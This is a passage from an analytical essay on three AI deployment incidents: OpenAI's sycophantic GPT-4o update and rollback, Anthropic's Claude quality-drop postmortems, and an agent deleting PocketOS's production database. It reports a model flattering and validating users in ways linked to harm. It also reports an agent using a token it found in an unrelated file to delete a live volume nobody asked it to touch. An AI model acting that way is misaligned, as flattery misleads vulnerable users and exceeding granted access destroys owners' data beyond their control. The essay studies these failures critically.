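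Rare harms are also hard to detect in A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that the company's measurements of bad responses in sensitive situations have wide margins of error, because such responses are very rare and the tests are relatively small. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 people on each version, that would be 7 people in the old version's group. If the new version doubled that number to 14, the difference could easily be chance. Among 500 million users, the same doubling would mean another 350,000 people.

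As a final check, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check", and it is meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. In April it caught one such problem, when some of the testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI therefore had good offline and A/B test results, but also a warning from some of its experts. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

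Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

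OpenAI had reasonable grounds for launching, but it could first have checked the testers' impression that something was wrong. A few testers' impressions are weaker evidence than the behaviour of many users, and people who have spent years shaping a product may dislike a change simply because it is unfamiliar. A company that stopped every release that felt wrong to someone would release very little. But the testers could have written a hundred prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, given them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each agreed. The short delay would have done little harm compared with a faulty release to hundreds of millions of people.

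Commercial incentives may have made that delay less attractive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure to Hill and Valentino-DeVries by saying that people come back to a useful product. That is often true, but people also come back to one that flatters them, and the return rate cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

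### Patching the prompt and restoring the old model

The repair took place in two stages:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
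| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first statement |

Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of ChatGPT's *system prompt*, OpenAI's instructions to the model, from before and after the fix. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Engineers can change the prompt without retraining or replacing the model, so new instructions can take effect quickly. Restoring an earlier model means switching a very large amount of traffic between versions, which OpenAI did over the course of a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

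A prompt patch is faster but weaker, because it leaves the model's training intact. Reinforcement learning had changed the numerical weights that determine how GPT-4o responds to every input, and the new instructions were only one more input. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than further training does. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told users that prompts are too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. A strong instruction against flattery might also lead a model to withhold deserved praise. Jang recalled that earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations had produced models that hedged compulsively.

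The patch also made a wrong diagnosis more likely. An OpenAI employee first said publicly that the original system prompt had unintended effects, which made the "vibe" instruction seem to be the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update to his post. The fault was in the newly trained model, so restoring the earlier GPT-4o was the right kind of repair. The later drops in the quality of Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, arose after release, while the model stayed the same.

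Outsiders had little information about the update while this was happening. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes gave too little information. Willison could compare the system prompts only because someone had extracted them from ChatGPT. A company that relied on ChatGPT for customer service would have had trouble finding out why the answers had changed.

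### What the rollback left in place

A rollback also restores any faults in the earlier version. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was itself sycophantic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI accepted this known weakness in behaviour rather than go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

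The rollback also could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, for example by leaving a job or breaking off a friendship. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Its two accounts do not mention any attempt to contact people who might have acted on bad advice. Contacting them would have been difficult, because OpenAI would first have had to find the harmful conversations among an enormous number of harmless ones, and reading them would have raised privacy concerns.

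The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute these cases to the April update, which was available for only a few days. But they describe ChatGPT validating users excessively throughout that spring and summer, long after the rollback that was supposed to fix the problem.

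### Making behaviour a reason to block a launch

OpenAI promised to introduce sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, let some volunteers try updates early, and explain even small updates publicly. Most importantly, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. A *launch-blocking criterion* is a condition that stops a release when the model fails it, however well the model does otherwise. OpenAI also committed to applying such criteria based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

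Under that promised rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But the rule included no threshold for how many testers must object or how strongly, so the managers who decide on a launch can still dismiss a doubt as not serious enough, which is more or less what happened in April.

OpenAI published the first sycophancy results in August 2025 in GPT-5's *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In direct response to the April failure, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. If the tests used a similar score, their results may slightly overstate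 the improvement, because the model was trained to do well on that measure.

Sycophancy did not become a standard heading in later cards. The GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 has no sycophancy test, and the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, doesn't list one. OpenAI may well still run these tests internally, but outsiders can no longer follow the results from one default model to the next.

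The cards report instead on mental health and *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress. The newer tests include long simulated conversations, which can reveal problems that a single reply would not. These tests cover the most dangerous effects of sycophancy but not all of it, because a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user dependent on it.

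The broader test suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) partly fills this gap. It measures how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec, including its guidance on personality and tone. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. But the suite has only 596 prompts for 225 areas of behaviour, an average of fewer than three each, so a model could become much more sycophantic and its overall score would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point.

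In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new one, a statistically significant increase. A/B tests showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two results differed. It had promised a similar investigation for GPT-5.5 Instant a few months earlier, after a smaller decline in emotional-reliance scores that was not statistically significant.

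This resembles the April 2025 decision, because favourable results from real users again outweighed a warning from another test. In OpenAI's favour, it looked for the specific harm this time and not only for approval, it published the unfavourable result, and the simulated conversations are deliberately harder than ordinary use. But a small A/B test is poor at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5.1 addendum, so finding no increase was only mildly reassuring.

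### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and some users found it cold. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o and, according to VentureBeat, organised under the hashtag #Keep4o to defend its conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

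The pressure affected later models too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1, released in November, was more conversational. In offline tests, its Instant version did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced. A/B tests also showed a decline, but it was too uncertain to establish much. These results don't prove that the warmer manner caused the decline, but they are a reason to test for emotional reliance whenever a company makes a chatbot friendlier.

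OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers. The company said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more of the warmth that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people were attached to the model, because free users had not been able to choose it since August 2025. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, it could still represent several hundred thousand people.

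The two withdrawals went differently because people had used GPT-4o for much longer than the April update. In April, OpenAI removed an update that was a few days old, and its most vocal users were glad. By August, people had built habits, creative work and something like friendships around GPT-4o, so removing it caused problems of its own. A flaw in a chatbot's personality gets harder to correct the longer the flawed version stays in use, even if the engineering is no harder.

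### When users' approval is a good measure

Approval is a useful measure mainly when people can judge an answer at the time. A programmer whose new code crashes will press thumbs-down, and that rating will be accurate. But someone with a bad business plan may be delighted with ChatGPT's praise and find out a year later, or never, that it was worthless. The refund agent would have the same problem if the shop trained it on customers' ratings, because customers would rate it highly for wrongly refunding "final sale" items.

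More capable models might help, because a model that understands a business plan better can criticize it better. The compliance rates that Guo and Wolfe measured have generally risen with newer models. But GPT-5 became less sycophantic after OpenAI trained it specifically to be, so its improvement is not evidence that capability is enough. HH had also done well on tests of intelligence. According to VentureBeat, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because it was clumsy, and that future systems would hide it better. If that is right, a more capable model trained on approval would draw fewer complaints and need more careful testing.

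Such tests need a measure that doesn't improve when the user is pleased. One simple method is to give a model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and compare the two responses. If the model isn't flattering the user, both responses should identify the same faults.

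## Claude's quality drops of 2025 and 2026: faults outside the model

Users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained in August 2025 and again in March 2026 that its answers had got worse. They were right both times, although the models themselves had not changed. The faults were in the software that runs Claude and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI could undo its flattering update by restoring an earlier model, but Anthropic had no faulty model to withdraw, so it first had to find out which of its other changes had caused the problems.

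The company published two postmortems, which are engineering reports on what went wrong and why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Together they describe six faults:

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days |
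| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Most probable token dropped | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Length limit in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

Some users waited longer for the first repair, which took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud. In 2026, at least one of the three faults was active on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20.

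### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models through Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic aims to give them the same quality everywhere.

The first fault was in the software that chooses a server for each request. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a *context window* of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. From August 5, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. The postmortem doesn't explain why short requests did badly there. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16%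 of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. If each message in a ten-message conversation had a separate 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 8% of conversations would contain a misrouted message, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of conversations would be affected, but every answer in them could be bad. Some people therefore repeatedly got bad answers while their colleagues noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, whereas on Vertex AI the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

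The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers that affected how the model chose tokens. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

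The first public notice of trouble appears to describe this fault. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes its report that Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's largest model, had given worse answers for 56.5 hours before the company rolled back an update. Sonnet 4 had the same problem for another five days. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

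The third fault did the reverse and sometimes removed the best token from the choice. It arose in several steps:

1. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so each model is spread over tens of chips or more. To find the most probable tokens, the chips have to compare their results, which takes time. Anthropic saved time with an *approximate top-k* operation, a quick search that is allowed to make mistakes among the least probable tokens.
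2. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the *compiler*, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 look equal when rounded to two digits but not when written with four, so different parts of the program could disagree about which was highest. The engineers added a workaround.
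3. In August 2025, they rewrote this part of the program to solve the precision problem properly and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. With certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, the quick search returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

A model completing "The capital of France is" might then be unable to choose "Paris". The bug was hard to catch because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Its behavior even depended on whether the engineers had debugging tools turned on. Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

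### Three changes to Claude Code

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking generally produces better work, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the effort to high, and the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen to some users. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4 and told users why.

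This trade-off was deliberate and, on those test results, defensible. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7 and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

A small average loss can hide a large loss on difficult work. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy enough that the agent succeeds at either effort setting, and the lower setting cuts its success rate on the rest from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only two percentage points, but someone who uses the agent only for difficult tasks loses a third of their successes.

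Easy tests may not show any loss of quality at lower effort. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran a mid-tier model 18 times on two small sets of coding and mathematics problems. It got full marks at low, medium and high effort, and only the time differed. The highest setting is not necessarily the safest default. Saxton quotes advice from Anthropic that too much effort can harm an answer, because the model keeps deliberating after it has run out of evidence.

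The caching bug came from a change meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. To avoid processing a long conversation from scratch at every turn, Anthropic keeps a processed copy in temporary storage, called a *cache*, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. After an hour's break, the whole conversation must therefore be processed again, which is expensive. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where the next message would use a significant part of the user's allowance.

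From March 26, Claude Code removed old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. It should have done this once and kept all later reasoning, but it removed everything except the latest block at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude had decided before the user's lunch break to leave an odd-looking function alone because another program needed it. After the break, Claude could still see the function but not its reason for keeping it, so it might delete it. Users described an agent that was forgetful, repeated itself and made strange tool choices. The repeated deletions also kept making the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

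The last fault was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

Engineers investigating the complaints then ran *ablations*, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. When a team runs many tests, one may show a drop by chance, but chance is less likely to explain the same drop in two models. Users of Opus 4.7 could hardly have identified the cause, because the model and the instruction had arrived on the same day and they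 had never seen one without the other.

### Why detection was slow

A failed request is easy to detect. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported an unusual number of errors at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40. A bad answer is harder to detect because it is fluent and on time, and the server records the request as successful.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning that nobody discovered them until an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The sample is small, and because it contains only documented failures, it can't show how many remain unnoticed.

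In both episodes, users noticed the drop before Anthropic's tests detected it, but the first complaints looked like the usual variation in user complaints. Claude's skill also hid the faults in 2025, because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, an agent may run the code, see the error and fix it. A test that scores only the finished program will then record a success, even though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

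In 2026, many of Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one, to try new features. An internal experiment made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Once engineers started looking for the bug, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

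Anthropic described the idle sessions that triggered the bug as a corner case. Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open while writing about the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. One enthusiast's habits don't show how common these sessions are, but Anthropic could probably have counted how many sessions people resume after an hour, without reading their contents, and then included resumed sessions in its tests.

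The faults overlapped and affected different models, platforms and users at different times, so the reports contradicted one another and seemed to have no common cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers, because the change was routine.

Outside benchmarks were also inconclusive. Eastgate Software, summarising an article in The Register from April 13, 2026, reported that benchmark data showed no significant decline in Claude's performance. But benchmarks often test a model through its *API*, the interface that lets other programs use it. None of the three faults in 2026 affected Claude's API, so a test run that way would have missed them all.

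### How many tests reveal a three-point drop

Anthropic admitted in its first postmortem that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The arithmetic shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose Claude Code completes 80% of tasks before a change and 77% afterwards, and each version attempts its own random set of tasks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed, which in this case becomes:

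tasks per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two common choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% *power*). The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 tasks for each version. With only 300 tasks each, the team would detect the drop about one time in seven.

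Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, because a hard task is then hard for both:

| Design | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 2,940 per version |
| The same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between results | 1,470 |
| The same tasks, with different results on 10% of them | 860 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon explain why this works in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). A task that both versions pass, or both fail, provides no evidence about which version is better, so only the tasks with different results count. The last row of the table would have about 86 of these. If nothing had changed, about 43 would go from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. After a three-point drop, the expected numbers are 56 and 30, respectively. Kübler and colleagues found that this method could detect drops as small as 0.3%. They also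 recommend leaving out tasks that are unlikely to change, which let them shorten one benchmark by almost half.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Fifty tasks about the same program are not independent, so they provide less evidence than fifty tasks about different programs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate their standard errors, the usual measure of random variation, by 40 to 60%. If the true error is twice the reported one, the team needs four times as many tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's varying answers typically add more noise than the choice of questions, so repeating each task can help.

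Averages are especially poor at revealing faults that affect few requests. Suppose misrouted Sonnet 4 requests had succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success would fall by about a third of a percentage point, and a team would need nearly 250,000 tasks per version to detect the drop. In the worst hour, when the misrouted share was highest, they would have needed about 680 per version. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only a few dozen tasks per group at any time during the month.

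Some faults can be found without statistics. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the programmer Mike Hearn criticises the apparent lack of *unit tests*, which check one small part of a program. Such a test could give the quick search a list of numbers and check that it returned the largest, and a single wrong result would reveal the bug. Hearn has a point, and it is odd that Anthropic's proposed remedies were mostly more evaluations of answers. But the bug appeared only under certain conditions, which a unit test would have had to recreate.

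Testing after release involves another compromise. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes production monitoring as finding when a stream of scores shifts, while balancing false alarms against delay. A team that ran a separate test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year for each model on each platform, and engineers would soon ignore them. A team that waited for stronger evidence, running 300 new tasks a day, would need ten days to collect 2,940 tasks, but the length limit was in use for only four days.

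### Debugging without reading conversations

Engineers who can't reproduce a fault usually want to read the conversations in which it occurred. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when they can read them, particularly if the user has not reported the conversation. The controls protect people who give Claude private documents or their employer's code, but they also slowed the search for the causes of the 2025 faults.

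Voluntary reports are the simplest way to avoid the conflict. Anthropic says users helped it find the faults by using its feedback commands or posting examples that others could reproduce. But users report only what they notice, so they may never report a wrong answer that looks plausible.

Automatic checks can search answers for particular symptoms without anyone reading them. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. A similar check on live answers could record only how often Thai text appeared in replies to English prompts. That check would catch the second fault but not the first, which had no such visible sign.

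Anthropic also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. These tests pass through the same routing software as users' requests, and they expose nobody's data because the company writes them itself. But they cover only situations the company thought of. For example, a test that starts a new session every time would never have triggered the caching bug.

Customers can do some of this work too. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun editing code before studying it and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she found fit the faults it describes.

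### Prompts and defaults as releases

After April 2026, Anthropic began to treat changes to prompts and settings more like software releases. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue testing the effect of each line, and to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also said more staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and instructions written for one model would apply only to that model.

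Anthropic promised a *gradual rollout* and a *soak period* for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. A gradual rollout begins with a small share of users, and a soak period runs the change for some time so that slow or rare problems can appear. A soak period could help catch a fault like the caching bug, which appeared only in sessions more than an hour old. But engineers introduced that change to improve efficiency and might not have classified it as a risk to intelligence. The rule would be safer if it covered any change to the model's input.

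Gradual rollouts also limit damage only if measurements are good enough to detect worse answers in the first small group. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups in 2025, and the faults still reached everyone else.

Testing each line of a 30-line prompt requires 30 single removals, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two harmless lines would appear to matter. Finding combined effects, like those OpenAI suspected in its April update, would also require testing 435 pairs of lines. According to Anthropic, the length limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes.

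Some critics objected more to Anthropic's silence than to the faults. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not only an explanation weeks later. InfoQ quoted a commenter who felt deceived when Anthropic changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Anthropic has since opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. A dated public list of changes to prompts and defaults would be more useful to a company trying to find out why its agent's behavior changed.

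Others suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and most of the faults look like ordinary accidents. The lower effort setting is less clear-cut, because Anthropic chose to give most users less thinking per answer. It announced the change and gave a reason, but users would find the effect hard to distinguish from a worse model.

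### Would better models have prevented this?

The best evidence that capability can replace some of this work comes from the caching bug, which passed several layers of checking three weeks before Opus 4.7 was released. Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes using newer models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the code repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

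However, it was only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes contained it. The postmortem doesn't report how many false warnings Opus 4.7 gave, and a reviewer that flags every change isn't useful. Even this success required better engineering as well as a better model, because the model needed access to the right repositories, which Anthropic is now adding to the product.

Better models may also need fewer instructions. Huxiu's *Anthropic 发布 Claude Opus 5，性能接近 Fable 5 但价格减半* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its Claude 5 models with no measurable loss on coding tests. A shorter prompt has fewer instructions that can conflict. But Anthropic's tests had also shown no loss from the length limit until engineers ran a broader set, so the new result is reassuring only if the tests were large and varied enough to detect a loss.

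A more capable model would not have corrected the routing error or restored reasoning that Claude Code had already deleted. It might have produced better answers despite both faults, but that would also have made the faults harder to notice.

### Later complaints

The 2026 faults show that Anthropic had not applied the care it took with its servers in 2025 to the whole product. They don't show that the 2025 remedies failed, because those remedies concerned the servers and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code.

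There is little evidence about the 2026 remedies. InfoQ reports one user's claim that instructions about brevity remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the length limit. Both could be true, since a prompt can ask for short answers in more than one place. In August, BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) reported an allegation that Anthropic was running an A/B test in which "high" effort behaved like the old "low" for some users. The item is 60 words long and includes no measurements, so it is weak evidence.

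In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) describes complaints made within a week of Opus 5's July release, including that it rewrote large sections of code to fix a small bug. These complaints concern a new model's behaviour and are not evidence of another hidden fault in the software around it. Maier's broader criticism is that the seller of a hosted model can change its quality with controls that buyers cannot see.

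Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities it assigns. A shift in them suggests the provider has changed something. The researchers checked 189 API services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They estimate the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

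Such a shift doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, and the method works only when a provider discloses the probabilities. It would also have missed the Claude Code faults, because it queries the API directly. To catch those, a customer would have to run its own tasks regularly through the same version of Claude Code that its staff use, and leave some sessions idle for more than an hour.

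## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026: permissions, guardrails and undo

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Railway later recovered the data. The software around the agent had given it far more authority than its task needed. That software was running as designed, unlike Claude Code, where faults had made an agent's work worse.

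### How the agent reached the live database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway *volume*, a virtual disk.

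To do this the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that works like a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but the token could also delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted held the *production* database, the one customers were using. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too.

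The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, although reports disagree about the date. Crane's post describes a Friday afternoon and calls April 23 "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Leib (2026), in the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, probably because Crane's post appeared on Saturday, April 25.

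Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover any data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The post drew more than 6.8 million views, and anyone who read only the post would think that three months of data had been permanently lost.

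Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes Crane's announcement of April 27. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case a data centre fails, but that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

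Crane told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive finding out. The restoration came about two days after the deletion. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so slow detection did not cause the delay.

### Which control would have helped

*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Organisations often ignore it because broad access is easier to set up and causes no trouble on most days. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

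Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have followed the principle. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's technical documentation, *Public API*, suggests that each is partly right. It lists tokens that limit where the holder can act, down to one environment in one project, but none that limit what the holder can do there.

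Crane's token was for changing web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the production service, even the narrowest token suitable for the job could probably have deleted the production volume.

| Control | Situation in April 2026 | Likely effect on this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Token for changing web addresses only | Railway did not offer one | Railway would have refused the request |
| Token for staging only | Railway offered one, but the agent found an account-wide token | Railway would have refused the request |
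| Confirmation by a person | Railway's dashboard required it, but its programming interface did not | Crane could have stopped the deletion, if he had read the request carefully |
| Delayed deletion | The dashboard waited 48 hours, but the programming interface deleted at once | PocketOS could have reversed the deletion itself |
| Backups held elsewhere | PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old, but Railway had its own | Railway's copies eventually saved the data |

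PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the separation failed because one token worked in both. It would have held only if the agent had been unable to read any production credential while working on staging.

Narrow tokens and confirmation prevent a deletion, while delays and outside backups make it recoverable. Prevention would have been better for the rental businesses because it would have avoided the disruption that Saturday. But the recovery controls cover more kinds of mistake, such as an authorized employee deleting the wrong volume. A delay is also the easiest of the five controls for a company like Railway to provide, because it protects customers who have never thought about token scope.

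### Written rules and enforced limits

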